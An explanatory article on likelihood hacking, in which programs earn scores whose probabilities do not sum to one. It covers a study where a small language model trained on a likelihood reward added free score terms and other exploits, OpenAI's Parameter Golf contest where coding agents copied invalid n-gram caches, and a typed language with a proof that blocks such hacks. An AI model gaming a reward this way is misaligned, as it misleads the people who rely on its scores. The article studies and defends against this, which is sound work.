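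A term labelled "bias_prior" reached the cap of 20 nats. It adds −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶), where p is the coin's probability of heads, which is about 7 nats at p = 0.5 and 69 nats at p = 0.001. This hack distorts the model's conclusions as well as its score. Three heads have a probability of p³, but the bonus multiplies that by roughly p⁻¹⁰, so the product grows as p shrinks, until p is around a millionth. After seeing three heads, the program therefore gives extra weight to values of p at which the coin almost never lands heads.

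One program used no free score. It computed the coin's probability of heads from the recorded flips, using the logit, a function that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, with 1 going to plus infinity and 0 to minus infinity. The program divided the logit by a positive random number, which left it infinite, then converted it back into a probability of exactly 1 or 0. In exact arithmetic, each of the eight datasets then has a likelihood of 1, so the total mass is 8 and the reward is 0. The total-mass check flagged this program, but a search for positive rewards would miss it.

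Some free scores also leave the reward in the honest range. One program added log(d + 1), where d is the number of flips. With three flips this makes M equal to 4, yet the program earned a reward of only −0.51. Counting positive rewards therefore underestimates how often the model inflated its score, while counting suspicious constructs overestimates it. For example, one program observed the flips a second time under a uniform distribution, but this changed nothing because the density is 1 everywhere. Its inflated score came entirely from a `Potential` term.

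Another experiment, on linear regression in PyMC, produced a program that treats the noise level σ as unknown and adds a harmless-looking term, log σ − 1, to the score. A code comment describes the term as a prior to improve identifiability (how well the data can determine the unknowns). By the formula above, the total mass M is the prior average of σ divided by e. The program's prior for σ is a half-Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tail makes that average infinite, so M is infinite too. The likelihood of any particular dataset can still be modest, so total mass can show that a score has lost its meaning without measuring how much the program gained on the data that determined its reward.

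The experiment gives little reason to think the model used labels such as "regularisation" to hide what it did. Human modellers use `Potential` for regularising terms, the prompt permitted it, and a small model could copy this habit without representing the result as a cheat. Three programs from the two runs contained the same exploit, −log p − log(1 − p) apart from tiny constants, which is at least 1.39 nats and grows without limit as p nears 0 or 1.

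### How much of this came from training

Hacking programs stayed a small minority throughout, and the evidence that training made them more common is weak. Karwowski and colleagues also sampled 200 programs from each of seven language models that they had not trained on this reward. A classifier based on simple rules flagged 11 of the 1,400 programs, or 0.79%. It flagged none from the largest general and coding Qwen3 models in the sample, which have 32 and 480 billion parameters. Mistral 7B had the highest rate, 2%, although only 6% of its programs were valid.

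The closest comparison is the total-mass check, which flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs (1.1%) across six training runs without a safety check in the loop. The two rates come from different tests and different models, and they are close enough that the difference could easily be chance. The samples behind the peaks of 12.5% and 20% were probably small. The six runs averaged 160 programs each, so if these two runs were typical, the check covered five or six programs at each step, and the 20% peak could be a single flagged program.

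The paper's wording has become more cautious. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes training as "driving violation rates well above the untrained-model baseline". The latest version reports only that the models discovered exploits within the first few steps of both runs. Even "discovered" may overstate the role of training, because one exploit, worth +7.62 nats, dates from step 0, presumably before the first update.

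These runs therefore show that a small model writes likelihood-hacking programs when the language allows them, and that doing so earns far more reward than better modelling can. They do not show the takeover that Jose and Stastny saw when the prompt described the trick and honest programs could not pass. Here the prompt only listed the construct, and honest programs earned ordinary scores. About two of the 800 programs requested at each step had a positive reward, so most groups of answers probably contained none, and the update in those groups depended only on differences between ordinary scores.

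## Unnormalised scores in a public contest: OpenAI's Parameter Golf

Likelihood hacking has also appeared where nobody was testing for it. In spring 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a public contest for the best language model that fits in 16 MB, code included, and trains in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. More than 1,000 people entered. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, most mentioned using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. Some entrants reported scores far below those of any valid model in the contest, because their models' probabilities added up to more than 1.

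### Bits per byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The contest's score, bits per byte (BPB), uses the probabilities of the tokens that did come next:

BPB = −Σ log₂ p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) / number of bytes

The score is a log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A model that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability scores 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 on held-out web text. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the contest's 2,037 pull requests (the proposed code changes people submitted as entries). They found that the best verified score by the deadline was 1.058. Single techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%.

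If the probabilities at every position add up to 1, the probabilities of all possible texts also add up to 1. But the formula needs only the true token's probability at each position, and the entrants' own scripts computed it. An entry could therefore report a score without computing the probabilities it assigned to the other tokens.

### Hashed n-gram caches

In late March many entries added an n-gram cache, a table that counts how often each token followed each short sequence of tokens earlier in the text. The program blends the language model's probability for a token with the cache's estimate, which is the number of times that token followed the current sequence divided by the number of times the sequence occurred. The table starts empty, so it uses none of the 16 MB.

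To save memory, the entries used hashing, which assigns each sequence to one of about four million slots. Unrelated sequences often share a slot and add to each other's counts. TimPietrusky's *Record: Order-13 Full-Rescore N-gram* described these collisions as "beneficial smoothing" and reported a score of 0.0939, while its language model alone scored about 1.124.

An example with a four-word vocabulary shows where such gains can come from. Suppose the current sequence has occurred four times, followed once by each word, and collisions have raised the words' counts from 1 each to 3, 3, 2 and 4. The program gives the language model and the cache equal weight.

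| Next word | Language model | Cache (count ÷ 4) | Blend | Blend with cache counts ÷ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| ran | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.183 |
| sat | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.217 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The program computes only the row for the word that comes next. Whichever word that is, the blend scores better than the language model. If the language model's probabilities are correct, the average loss falls from 1.85 bits per word to 0.99, although the cache contains no useful information. Dividing the counts by their sum, 12, makes the blend add up to 1, and the average loss rises to 1.92 bits, which shows that the cache was making the predictions slightly worse.

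Much the same happened to a real entry. Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, suspected that part of the gain from caches was false and rewrote the program to look up all 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary. The reported score went from 0.2722 to 0.3922, and Idan3011 took the difference to be the false part. But the new version still divided by the wrong number. For a token with count c and language-model probability p, its cache estimate was

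(c + βp) / (C + β)

where C is the count for the preceding sequence and β, set to 2, controls how much the language model contributes. Adding this up over the vocabulary gives (S + β) / (C + β), where S is the sum of all the tokens' counts. The total is 1 only if S equals C, and collisions make S larger.

AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, found that the denominator was wrong, replaced C with S and ran the program again. The new score was 1.5134, worse than the 1.1474 that the language model scored alone. At about 2.4 bytes per token, the flawed formula had multiplied the typical true token's probability by more than six. Idan3011 agreed that the whole gain came from collisions and withdrew the entry.

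The lowest score in OpenAI's *Pull requests*, the public list of entries, is 0.00000035. The validation text is about 151 million bytes long, so this score would mean that 53 bits, less than seven bytes, are enough to encode all of it.

### Looking at the true token

A program can also cheat with probabilities that add up to 1 at every position, if it looks at the true token before setting them. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a participant's history of the contest, describes an entry that guessed the next token from recent text and raised its probability. Some of the entry's rules first checked whether the true token continued the current word, and applied the boost only if it did. As with the coin program that set its bias to the recorded flip, the probabilities of all possible texts then no longer add up to 1, but adding up the probabilities at one position does not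 reveal this. Leaked targets and missing normalisation are therefore both likelihood hacking, but they need different checks.

aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record: Budgeted Two-Pass N-gram Backoff*, reported 0.118 by scoring the text once to fill a cache and then rescoring the early parts with the fuller cache. An organiser, valerio-oai, closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had already learned from.

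A method called SLOT fitted a small set of extra parameters to each stretch of text and then scored the same stretch. Maio reports a score of 0.7406 with SLOT in *Return to the Competition*. When Maio fitted the parameters only to tokens that the program had already scored, the result was slightly worse than without SLOT.

### The ruling, and entries that copied the fault

On 27 March 2026 the organisers disallowed the hashed caches. In TimPietrusky's thread, valerio-oai cited both faults, writing that the caches "do not renormalize correctly" and "look ahead to the target token to mix probabilities". The faults are easy to confuse here because a cache must look up a token to find its count. This is harmless if the program does it for every token and divides by the total. These entries looked up only the true token, so nothing reduced the probabilities of the others.

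The match rate in *0.8128 BPB* (shinegami-2002, 2026) is weaker evidence for the leak than it looks. The submission's cache found a match at 99.994% of positions, and a community reviewer argued that only a leak could explain such a rate. But the log covers 7.75 million positions and each table had about four million slots, so the tables were crowded enough that a search for almost any token would find a match.

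The contest started without a complete set of rules. Participants wrote four conditions while it was running: a token's probability may depend only on earlier tokens, the distribution must add up to 1, a program must score text before training on it, and it may score each token only once.

By then the fault had spread to other entries. OpenAI reports that when invalid entries scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and continued in the same direction. It gives no figures, but the pull requests contain examples. In aamodbhatt's thread, a commit linked to a Claude Code session described the two-pass method as "likely legal" and moved n-gram work ahead of improvements to the model. The entry by shinegami-2002, also written with Claude Code, took its hashing method from an earlier entry. A reviewer later found the same pattern of code in ten entries, including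 this one. Copying whatever scores highest creates optimisation pressure even without a training algorithm.

Another normalisation error appeared in April, in several entries that blended the language model with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts single bytes. The language model predicts tokens, so to get byte probabilities the entries spread each token's log-probability evenly over its bytes. A two-byte token with probability 0.25 gave each byte √0.25, or 0.5. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k explains the error with three tokens. Two of them start with the byte "a", are two bytes long and have probability 0.25 each. The third is the single byte "b", with probability 0.5. For the first byte, the entries' method gives "a" a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and "b" a probability of 0.5, which total 1.5 instead of 1. The correct probability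 for "a" is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

PPM-D appeared to improve one model's score from 1.083 to 1.032 with the flawed conversion, but the correct conversion gave 1.121, which is worse than the score without PPM-D. One of the invalid entries was leon2k2k2k's own.

These errors also complicate the later study. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9, which they suspected of leaking validation data. The PPM-D entries reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014, so the study probably kept most of them. In its strongest result, one kind of n-gram blending was associated with a gain of 0.080 even among competitive entries. Some of that gain could come from probabilities that did not add up to 1, and OpenAI had verified only 61 of the 1,478 collected scores.

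### Rules enforced by reviewers

Code review takes little computing time and lets reviewers permit any method they understand, but it takes up people's time and leads to late decisions. OpenAI sometimes received hundreds of entries a day and could not inspect them all by hand, so it built a bot based on Codex, its coding agent, to flag entries for human review. Maio's cache entry, which scored 0.9642, came into doubt on the day Maio published an article about it.

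Automated review also made mistakes. Two weeks after AnirudhRahul posted the corrected rerun, a community tool that searches for known code patterns classified it as "pure-neural" and reported no n-gram cache, even though the purpose of the rerun was to correct the program's n-gram cache.

### Asking for the whole distribution first

The organisers could instead have controlled the scoring. Their evaluator would give the entry all the earlier tokens and receive a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It would reveal the true token only after checking that no probability is negative and that they add up to 1. This would exclude both faults, provided the entry had no other access to the validation text.

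A language model computes the full distribution anyway, but a cache needs 1,024 lookups per position to do so, instead of one. Idan3011's program did all these lookups and finished its evaluation in 193 seconds, within the ten-minute limit. Its denominator was wrong, but correcting it takes only one more sum. Later entries had vocabularies of 8,192 tokens and would need eight times as many lookups. A reviewer in shinegami-2002's thread put the time for one rule-abiding n-gram stage at about 14.9 minutes, so some caches that follow the rules would exceed the limit.

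A program can also keep the total at 1 with less computation. If it multiplies the probability p of one guessed token by a, the new total is 1 + (a − 1)p, and dividing every probability by this number restores the total to 1. Doubling "cat" in the example gives a total of 1.4. After division, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and those of the other words fall, so the program gains only if its guess is good. The best final entry still boosted tokens predicted from recent text, but without the rules that used the true token.

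Revealing tokens one at a time takes longer than the lookups do. A model that has the whole text can compute distributions for thousands of positions in one pass. The validation text contains roughly 63 million tokens in the baseline vocabulary, which leaves about ten microseconds for each. To keep up, the evaluator would have to process many documents in parallel, which would hinder methods that learn from one document before scoring the next. A faster alternative is to change a true token and see whether any prediction that should not depend on it changes. Participants used this test to show that SLOT leaked targets, but the test can only find leaks in the cases they try.

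### Scoring a file that a decoder restores

Bits per byte is meant to measure compression, so the organisers could have scored a real compressed file. Arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into such a file:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
2. Keep the part that belongs to the true token, and divide it in the same way for the next token.
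3. After the last token, write down a binary fraction that identifies the remaining interval.

The width of that interval is the product of the true tokens' probabilities, so the file is at most about two bits longer than the sum in the BPB formula. A decoder runs the same model, finds which part contains the fraction and recovers the tokens in order. With the flawed blend from the example, the four words would need a total width of 2 in an interval of width 1, so their parts would overlap and the decoder could not always identify which word was encoded.

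Kraft's inequality extends this to every possible decoder. Let ℓ(y) be the length in bits of the file for text y, and suppose that no file is the beginning of another. Then

Σ 2^(−ℓ(y)) ≤ 1.

This is because a file of ℓ bits is the beginning of a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all binary strings of some great length. No string begins with two different files, so the fractions add up to at most 1. If we treat 2^(−ℓ(y)) as the likelihood of text y, where ℓ(y) is the length of its file in bits, the likelihoods of all texts also add up to at most 1, whatever the entrant's code does. A given decoder can restore at most 2⁵³ different texts from 53-bit files, so an entry could reach the lowest reported score only if the decoder already contained almost all of the text.

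Entries that rely on leaked targets also fail, because the decoder does not have the true token until it has decoded it. The same test would have caught an entry that converted all text to lower case, because its decoder could not restore the capitals. The organisers had to rule that entry out separately. Entries can still use caches and train on text that the decoder has already restored.

Decoding is as sequential as the token-by-token interface, and the organisers would also have to run the encoder. The encoder and decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities, because a small rounding difference can produce a wrong token and corrupt everything after it. GPU programs often round differently when data is batched differently, so entrants would have to give up some fast methods or make them exactly repeatable.

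A decoder can also contain part of the validation text. The 16 MB allowance equals about 0.85 bits per byte of that text, which is enough to make memorisation worthwhile. On the last day of the contest, several entries scored as low as 1.043 because a widely copied script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into their training data. Their probabilities could still add up to 1, and their files could still decode perfectly. Participants found the overlap by checking where the training data came from.

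## Three rules that keep a model normalised, and the proof

The Parameter Golf organisers could have prevented both faults by collecting a full distribution before revealing each true token. Karwowski and colleagues build the same order into the grammar of a small programming language, where a program must give a distribution for a data point before reading it. They prove that every program in this language has a total mass of exactly 1, which establishes the first of the four premises, that the rules are sound, for this language.

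They start from an unrestricted language with the constructs that make hacking possible in PyMC and Stan. Three rules reduce it to the safe fragment:

1. A program observes each data point exactly once and cannot use it in any other way beforehand. Afterwards, the data point is an ordinary value.
2. There is no free score.
3. A program cannot add two distributions together. It can still mix them with weights that add up to 1.

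### Separate lists for variables and data

The typing rules derive statements of the form

Γ; Δ ⊢ p : P(T).

Γ lists the ordinary variables that the program p can use, such as parameters and values it has already sampled. Δ lists the data points that p observes, and P(T) means that p returns a random result of type T. In a regression that predicts y from x, for example, x is in Γ and y is in Δ.

Programs are built from terms and distributions. Terms, such as β·x, compute ordinary values. Distributions, such as gauss(β·x, 1), a Gaussian with mean β·x and standard deviation 1, describe what a program samples or observes. In the unrestricted language, both can refer to data points, and a distribution has type Meas(T), which allows any total mass. In the safe fragment, the typing statements are Γ ⊢ t : T for terms and Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T) for distributions. These statements have no Δ, so neither terms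 nor distributions can refer to a data point that the program has yet to observe. Prob(T) covers only distributions with a total mass of 1.

In the rule for observing, the statement below the line follows if the statement above it holds:

```
       Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T)
─────────────────────────────
Γ; x:T ⊢ observe(x, D) : P(T)
```

If D is a normalised distribution that depends only on ordinary variables, then `observe(x, D)` is a program that uses up the data point x and no other. It returns the observed value, which the program can store only as an ordinary variable.

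The rule for `let` combines two programs:

```
Γ; Δ₁ ⊢ p₁ : P(U)     Γ, v:U; Δ₂ ⊢ p₂ : P(T)
────────────────────────────────────────────
   Γ; Δ₁ ⊔ Δ₂ ⊢ let v ← p₁ in p₂ : P(T)
```

The combined program runs p₁, stores the result in v and then runs p₂, which can use v. The symbol ⊔ joins two lists that share no names, so p₁ and p₂ cannot observe the same data point.

Conditionals have this rule:

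```
Γ; Δ₀ ⊢ p₀ : P(Bool)   Γ; Δ ⊢ p₁ : P(T)   Γ; Δ ⊢ p₂ : P(T)
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
       Γ; Δ₀ ⊔ Δ ⊢ if p₀ then p₁ else p₂ : P(T)
```

The condition p₀ can observe its own data, but the two branches must observe the same data as each other. Only one branch runs, so the program observes every point in Δ once, whichever one it is.

The remaining constructs, `return(t)` and `sample(D)`, have typing rules with an empty data list. A program that never observes y therefore has no y in its list and does not fit a task that includes y. If the rules required only that y be observed at most once, such a program would be valid and would assign a likelihood of 1 to every possible y.

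A program can still learn from data it has observed. This regression, one of the examples Karwowski and colleagues give, treats both x and y as data:

```
let β ← sample(gauss(0, 1)) in
let u ← observe(x, gauss(0, 1)) in
let _ ← observe(y, gauss(β·u, 1)) in
return(β)
```

The program first predicts x, then uses the value of x, now called u, to predict y. A similar rule in Parameter Golf let entries train on text once they had scored it.

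### Where the hacking programs fail

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the rules with a regression that samples a slope β and observes y under gauss(β·x, 1). Three small changes turn it into a hack, and the unrestricted language accepts all three.

| Change to the program | Why the safe fragment rejects it |
|---|---|
| Observes y a second time | The `let` rule would need y in both Δ₁ and Δ₂ |
| Observes y under gauss(β·x, 1) + gauss(β·x, 1) | No rule gives a sum of distributions the type Prob |
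| Adds the free score log(1 + exp(−10(\|β\| − 5))) | No rule covers `score` |

The free score is always positive, even though it looks like a penalty on steep slopes. It is about 50 nats at β = 0 and 40 nats at β = 1.

Removing `score` would not be enough if programs could observe constants. In the unrestricted language, `observe(0.3, gauss(0.3, 0.001))` is valid even though it is unrelated to the data. It multiplies the likelihood by the Gaussian's peak density, about 399, which adds about 6 nats to the log-likelihood. Users of the older languages BUGS and JAGS encode custom likelihoods with a similar trick. The safe `observe` prevents such calls by accepting only the name of a data point.

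The separate lists also exclude programs that read a data point too early. For example, the coin program that set its bias to the recorded flip has no derivation, because the bias is part of a distribution and distributions cannot refer to data.

### The proof

Let M(p) be the total mass of a program p for a fixed setting of its ordinary variables. Karwowski and colleagues prove that M(p) = 1 for every program in the safe fragment and every such setting. They use induction, showing that each construct has a total mass of 1 if its parts do, so the result holds for programs of any size.

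The proof begins with distributions. Gaussian and Bernoulli (single coin flip) distributions each have a total of 1 by their formulas. A mixture of two such distributions with weights α and 1 − α therefore has a total of α·1 + (1 − α)·1 = 1. The language computes α with the logistic function, which always lies between 0 and 1, so a program cannot choose invalid weights. The language also replaces invalid parameters with valid ones, for example by changing a negative standard deviation to 1. If an evaluator instead gave a likelihood of zero whenever a sampled standard deviation was negative, that part of the mass would be lost and M would fall below 1.

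The language can include other operations that build distributions, such as convolution, but the proof assumes that each one turns normalised distributions into normalised distributions. Whoever adds an operation has to prove this separately. If a developer added a Gaussian cut off at zero but forgot to double the remaining half, every program that observed data under it would have too little mass.

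The proof then considers the five program constructs.

`return(t)` observes nothing and produces one result with weight 1. The only possible dataset is the empty one, so M = 1.

`sample(D)` also observes nothing. Its likelihood is the total mass of D, which is 1.

`observe(x, D)` gives each value of x its density under D. Since D does not depend on x, integrating over x gives the total mass of D, which is again 1.

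For `let v ← p₁ in p₂`, suppose p₁ observes y₁ and p₂ observes y₂. Given y₁, the program p₁ produces results u with various weights, written μ(du | y₁). These weights add up to Z₁(y₁), the likelihood that p₁ gives to y₁, which need not be 1. The likelihood of both data points is then

Z(y₁, y₂) = ∫ Z₂(y₂; u) μ(du | y₁),

where Z₂(y₂; u) is the likelihood that p₂ gives to y₂ when v equals u. To find the total mass, we integrate over y₁ and y₂. Changing the order so that the integral over y₂ comes first gives

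M = ∫ [ ∫ ( ∫ Z₂(y₂; u) dy₂ ) μ(du | y₁) ] dy₁.

The innermost integral is the total mass of p₂ with v set to u. By the induction hypothesis it is 1 for every u, which leaves

M = ∫ [ ∫ μ(du | y₁) ] dy₁ = ∫ Z₁(y₁) dy₁ = 1.

This step shows why a program may reuse data already observed. Even if u is a copy of y₁, it is a fixed number while we integrate over y₂, and p₂ is normalised whatever that number is. The step would fail if p₂ were normalised only for some values of v. This is another reason to define likelihood hacking as a wrong total at even one setting of the parameters.

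Changing the order of integration also needs justification. Likelihoods are never negative, and Tonelli's theorem normally permits the change for non-negative functions. But the usual version assumes that the space divides into countably many pieces of finite mass, which may not be true under the weights μ produced by a program. Karwowski and colleagues therefore use a more general version, published in 2017 by their co-author Sam Staton. It requires only that the weights be a countable sum of finite measures, and they prove that this holds for every program in the language.

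For `if p₀ then p₁ else p₂`, let w₁(y₀) and w₂(y₀) be the weights that p₀ gives to "true" and "false" after observing its own data y₀. With y for the data of the branches, the likelihood is

Z(y₀, y) = w₁(y₀) Z₁(y) + w₂(y₀) Z₂(y).

Integrating over y turns Z₁ and Z₂ into 1 and leaves w₁(y₀) + w₂(y₀). This sum is the likelihood that p₀ gives to y₀, and it integrates to 1. This requires both branches to observe the same data. If a fair coin chose between observing a flip and ignoring it, the total mass would be ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5.

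### A coin that chooses between two Gaussians

The following program, also from Karwowski and colleagues, models a measurement that is equally likely to be precise or very noisy:

```
if sample(bern(0.5))
then observe(y, gauss(0, 1))
else observe(y, gauss(0, 10))
```

The condition samples a fair coin and observes nothing, so its data list is empty. Each branch observes y once under a normalised distribution. The `if` rule therefore accepts the program, with y as its only data point. The likelihood is

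Z(y) = ½ N(y; 0, 1) + ½ N(y; 0, 10),

where N(y; m, s) is the density of a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Each density integrates to 1, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1.

At y = 0 this program has a likelihood of 0.22, compared with 0.40 for the narrow Gaussian alone. At y = 5 it has 0.018, compared with about 0.0000015. The program scores better on outliers because it scores somewhat worse on typical values.

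A program that could look at y first and then choose whichever Gaussian gave it the higher density would have a total mass of about 1.80. The typing rules exclude this program because its condition would have to read y before observing it. Adding the two densities without the factors of one half would give a total mass of 2, and the ban on sums excludes that program. The language's mixture operation can also express the honest model, as `observe(y, mix(0; gauss(0, 1), gauss(0, 10)))`, where the logistic function turns 0 into a weight of one half.

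### Data the program has already seen

A total mass of 1 does not prevent memorisation. If the prompt includes a training measurement of 3.7, the language model can write

`observe(y, gauss(3.7, 0.000001))`.

The rules allow the number 3.7 because it is a constant in the program's text. The log density at y = 3.7 is 12.9 nats, and each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds another 2.3. A memorising program's score therefore has no upper limit on continuous data, whereas the coin program that predicted heads with certainty could not score above 0.

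Held-out data remove the advantage, because the same program scores about −500 billion nats if the next measurement is 4.7. This is why the formal set-up of Karwowski and colleagues draws the test data only after the program is finished. A fixed test set would protect less well in a long training run. A program that happened to put a narrow spike on one of the test values would earn a large reward, and training would make programs with that spike more common.

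### Data recorded on a grid

Even fresh test data can be predictable in a way that has nothing to do with the quality of the model. People record heights to the nearest centimetre, for instance, so a density can concentrate on whole numbers. Suppose heights follow a Gaussian with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm before rounding. If the language's built-in functions include rounding, a program can do this:

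```
let v ← sample(gauss(170, 7)) in
let _ ← observe(y, gauss(round(v), σ)) in
return(v)
```

The program samples a height, rounds it, and predicts that the recorded value will be within a tiny distance σ of the rounded height. It satisfies all three rules, and its total mass is 1. The table compares its average score on new heights with that of an honest program that observes y under gauss(170, 7).

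| Program | Average held-out score, in nats |
|---|---|
| Honest Gaussian | −3.36 |
| Spikes with σ = 10⁻³ | 2.62 |
| Spikes with σ = 10⁻⁶ | 9.53 |
| Spikes with σ = 10⁻⁹ | 16.44 |

All four programs give almost the same probability to each recorded height. The spikes add log(1/(σ√(2π))) to the score for every height, just as a free score would. In double-precision arithmetic, the usual format for such calculations, σ can be as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so this bonus can reach roughly 700 nats per height.

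*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes the same problem for image models, which often treat whole-number pixel values as continuous. Their likelihood can then become arbitrarily high "even on test data".

This is consistent with the soundness theorem, which concerns only the total mass. But the result that a higher expected score means a smaller KL divergence does not apply here. Karwowski and colleagues derive it for data with a probability density, assuming that the average size of the log density is finite. Rounded heights have no density, because all their probability is on isolated points. Their KL divergence from any density is therefore infinite, so it cannot rank programs.

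Some safe programs have an infinite likelihood at particular data values. In one example from the paper, the program samples v from gauss(0, 1) and observes y under gauss(0, exp(−v²)). The density averaged over v is infinite at y = 0 and finite everywhere else. Karwowski and colleagues note that such values have measure zero and conclude that they cause no difficulty in their setting. This is correct for data with a density, because the probability that y is exactly 0 is then zero. But if a measurement were rounded to 0, the program would earn an infinite reward.

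### Adding noise or scoring intervals

The usual remedy is dequantisation, which means adding random noise to spread each recorded value over the interval that rounds to it. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) calls this standard practice. For heights in centimetres, the evaluator would add a number u drawn uniformly between −½ and ½ to each recorded height x. A short argument in *Flow++* (2019), a paper on image models, shows why this works. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so for a program with density q,

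average of log q(x + u) ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du = log Q(x).

Here Q(x) is the probability the program assigns to the whole interval around x. A probability is at most 1, so the average score cannot exceed 0, however narrow the spikes are. With σ = 10⁻⁶, the spike program would now average about −40 billion nats, because almost every noisy height misses the spikes. The honest program would still score about −3.36. The noisy heights also have a proper density, so the KL result applies to them again.

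The evaluator can also calculate Q(x) directly and use log Q(x) as the score, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes for lossless compression. For a Gaussian, Q(x) is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at the two ends of the interval. The spike program then gets the same score, the log of the probability it gives to each whole centimetre, for any very small σ. In the core language, a designer could store heights as whole numbers from a finite range and add an operation that converts a continuous distribution into interval probabilities. This operation would preserve normalisation, as the proof requires, provided that the lowest interval extended to minus infinity and the highest to plus infinity.

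Interval probabilities give an exact score, but they require a lot of computation when a distribution covers many values jointly, because the integral is over a box with one dimension per value. Adding noise avoids the integral but gives only a lower bound on log Q(x). The bound is exact if the density is constant within each interval. According to *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020), it also allows direct comparison between discrete and continuous models, which is useful when some programs represent heights as whole numbers and others as real numbers.

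A closer bound comes from fitting the noise along with the model. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) gives the formula for noise with density r(u | x):

log Q(x) ≥ average of [log q(x + u) − log r(u | x)].

Concentrating the noise on a spike raises the first term, but it also raises log r, which the formula subtracts. If the program being scored supplied r, the evaluator would have to ensure that r was normalised, because a false value of r would restore the unearned score.

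The bound on log Q(x) also depends on the width of the intervals. Image researchers often divide pixel values by 256, which makes each interval 1/256 wide and adds a term of −log 256 to the bound. *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes the correction as adding log 256 to the log-likelihood, but that sign is right only for a loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood. An evaluator that added log 256 to a reward instead of subtracting it would overstate the reward by about 11 nats per pixel. Every program would gain the same amount, so their ranking would not change, but the score would no longer be a valid bound on the log-likelihood.

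### What the core language leaves out

The theorem covers a language without recursion, higher-order functions or floating-point numbers, all of which are common in real languages.

Recursion can destroy mass because a program may never finish. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) gives an example that generates random arithmetic expressions. The program samples a number k between 0 and 1 from a distribution that favours high values. Each call then stops with probability k and otherwise makes two more calls. If k is below one half, the calls can multiply faster than they stop, and the expression grows forever with probability 1 − k/(1 − k). Averaged over k, about 4.6% of runs never end. If such a program observed a data point after finishing the expression, its total mass would be about 0.954. This would lower its score slightly but still count as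 likelihood hacking. Extending the theorem to recursive programs would therefore require a proof that they finish with probability 1.

Higher-order functions let a program store functions and pass them around like other values. A function that observes y could then be called twice, so the exactly-once rule would have to apply to the function as well as to y. The theorem is about exact real numbers, so floating-point numbers are a problem for the third premise, that the evaluator is correct.

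### Earlier typed languages

Type systems for probabilistic programs existed before likelihood hacking had a name, but researchers designed them for other guarantees.

*Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (Gorinova, Gordon and Sutton, 2018) introduces SlicStan, a version of Stan without fixed program blocks. SlicStan gives each variable one of three levels: data, model or generated quantity. Information can flow only in that order, so data cannot depend on unknown parameters, and generated quantities cannot affect the model's density. Gorinova and colleagues prove this property, and also prove that their translation into Stan preserves a program's meaning. That meaning is an unnormalised log density, stored in a variable called `target`, which a program can change directly. The levels also let a data point affect the distribution that scores it, which the safe fragment forbids.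 For example, `y ~ normal(y, 0.001)` is well typed, although it gives every possible y the same high density and so has infinite total mass. These limitations don't matter for SlicStan's purpose, which is to find posteriors.

The type Prob has a precedent in *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (Dash, Kaddar and colleagues, 2022). Kaddar and Staton worked on both that paper and the safe fragment. The paper's language separates normalised programs, of type Prob, from programs of type Meas, which can use `score`. In Prob, deleting an unused random draw doesn't change the program's meaning, so a program can define an infinite sequence of random values and compute only those it needs. This fails in Meas, because an unused part of the sequence might contain a score. Dash and colleagues prove that if infinite sequences in Meas followed the same equations, finding a program's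 score could require solving the halting problem.

Their types guarantee that a prior is normalised, but not that a marginal likelihood is. To observe a measurement d, a program calls `score` with the density at d. Since d is an ordinary number, the program can do this twice. It can also add any other score, and the result has type Meas in every case. Karwowski and colleagues still require distributions to be normalised, but replace `score` with an `observe` that uses up its data point.

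The guide types of Wang and colleagues are closer to the safe fragment. Some inference methods use a second program, called a guide, to propose values for a model's unknown quantities. If the guide can never propose some value that is possible under the model, the method may give wrong results. Wang and colleagues treat the model and the guide as programs that exchange messages, and use types to describe the order and kind of those messages. They prove that if both programs follow the same type, they can produce exactly the same values. Observations go through a separate channel, and both branches of a conditional must send the same sequence of observations, much as both branches must use the same Δ in the safe fragment. Their language allows recursion and more general conditionals than an earlier system that also checked guides against models.

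Wang and colleagues' core language has no free score. Its built-in distributions are normalised, and a program receives an observed value only from the statement that scores it. A program that has no recursion and gets all its data through the observation channel therefore appears to have a total mass of 1. They do not prove this, because their theorem compares which values two programs can produce and does not depend on either program's total mass.

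## Enforcing the rules in PyMC and Stan

The soundness theorem covers a small language that nobody uses for real models. To apply it to practical languages, Karwowski and colleagues reduce the small language's typing rules to two conditions. A program must observe each data point exactly once, before any other use, and its score must come only from these observations, under normalised distributions. They built two checkers based on these conditions, SafePyMC for PyMC and SafeStan for Stan.

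### Free scores in common languages

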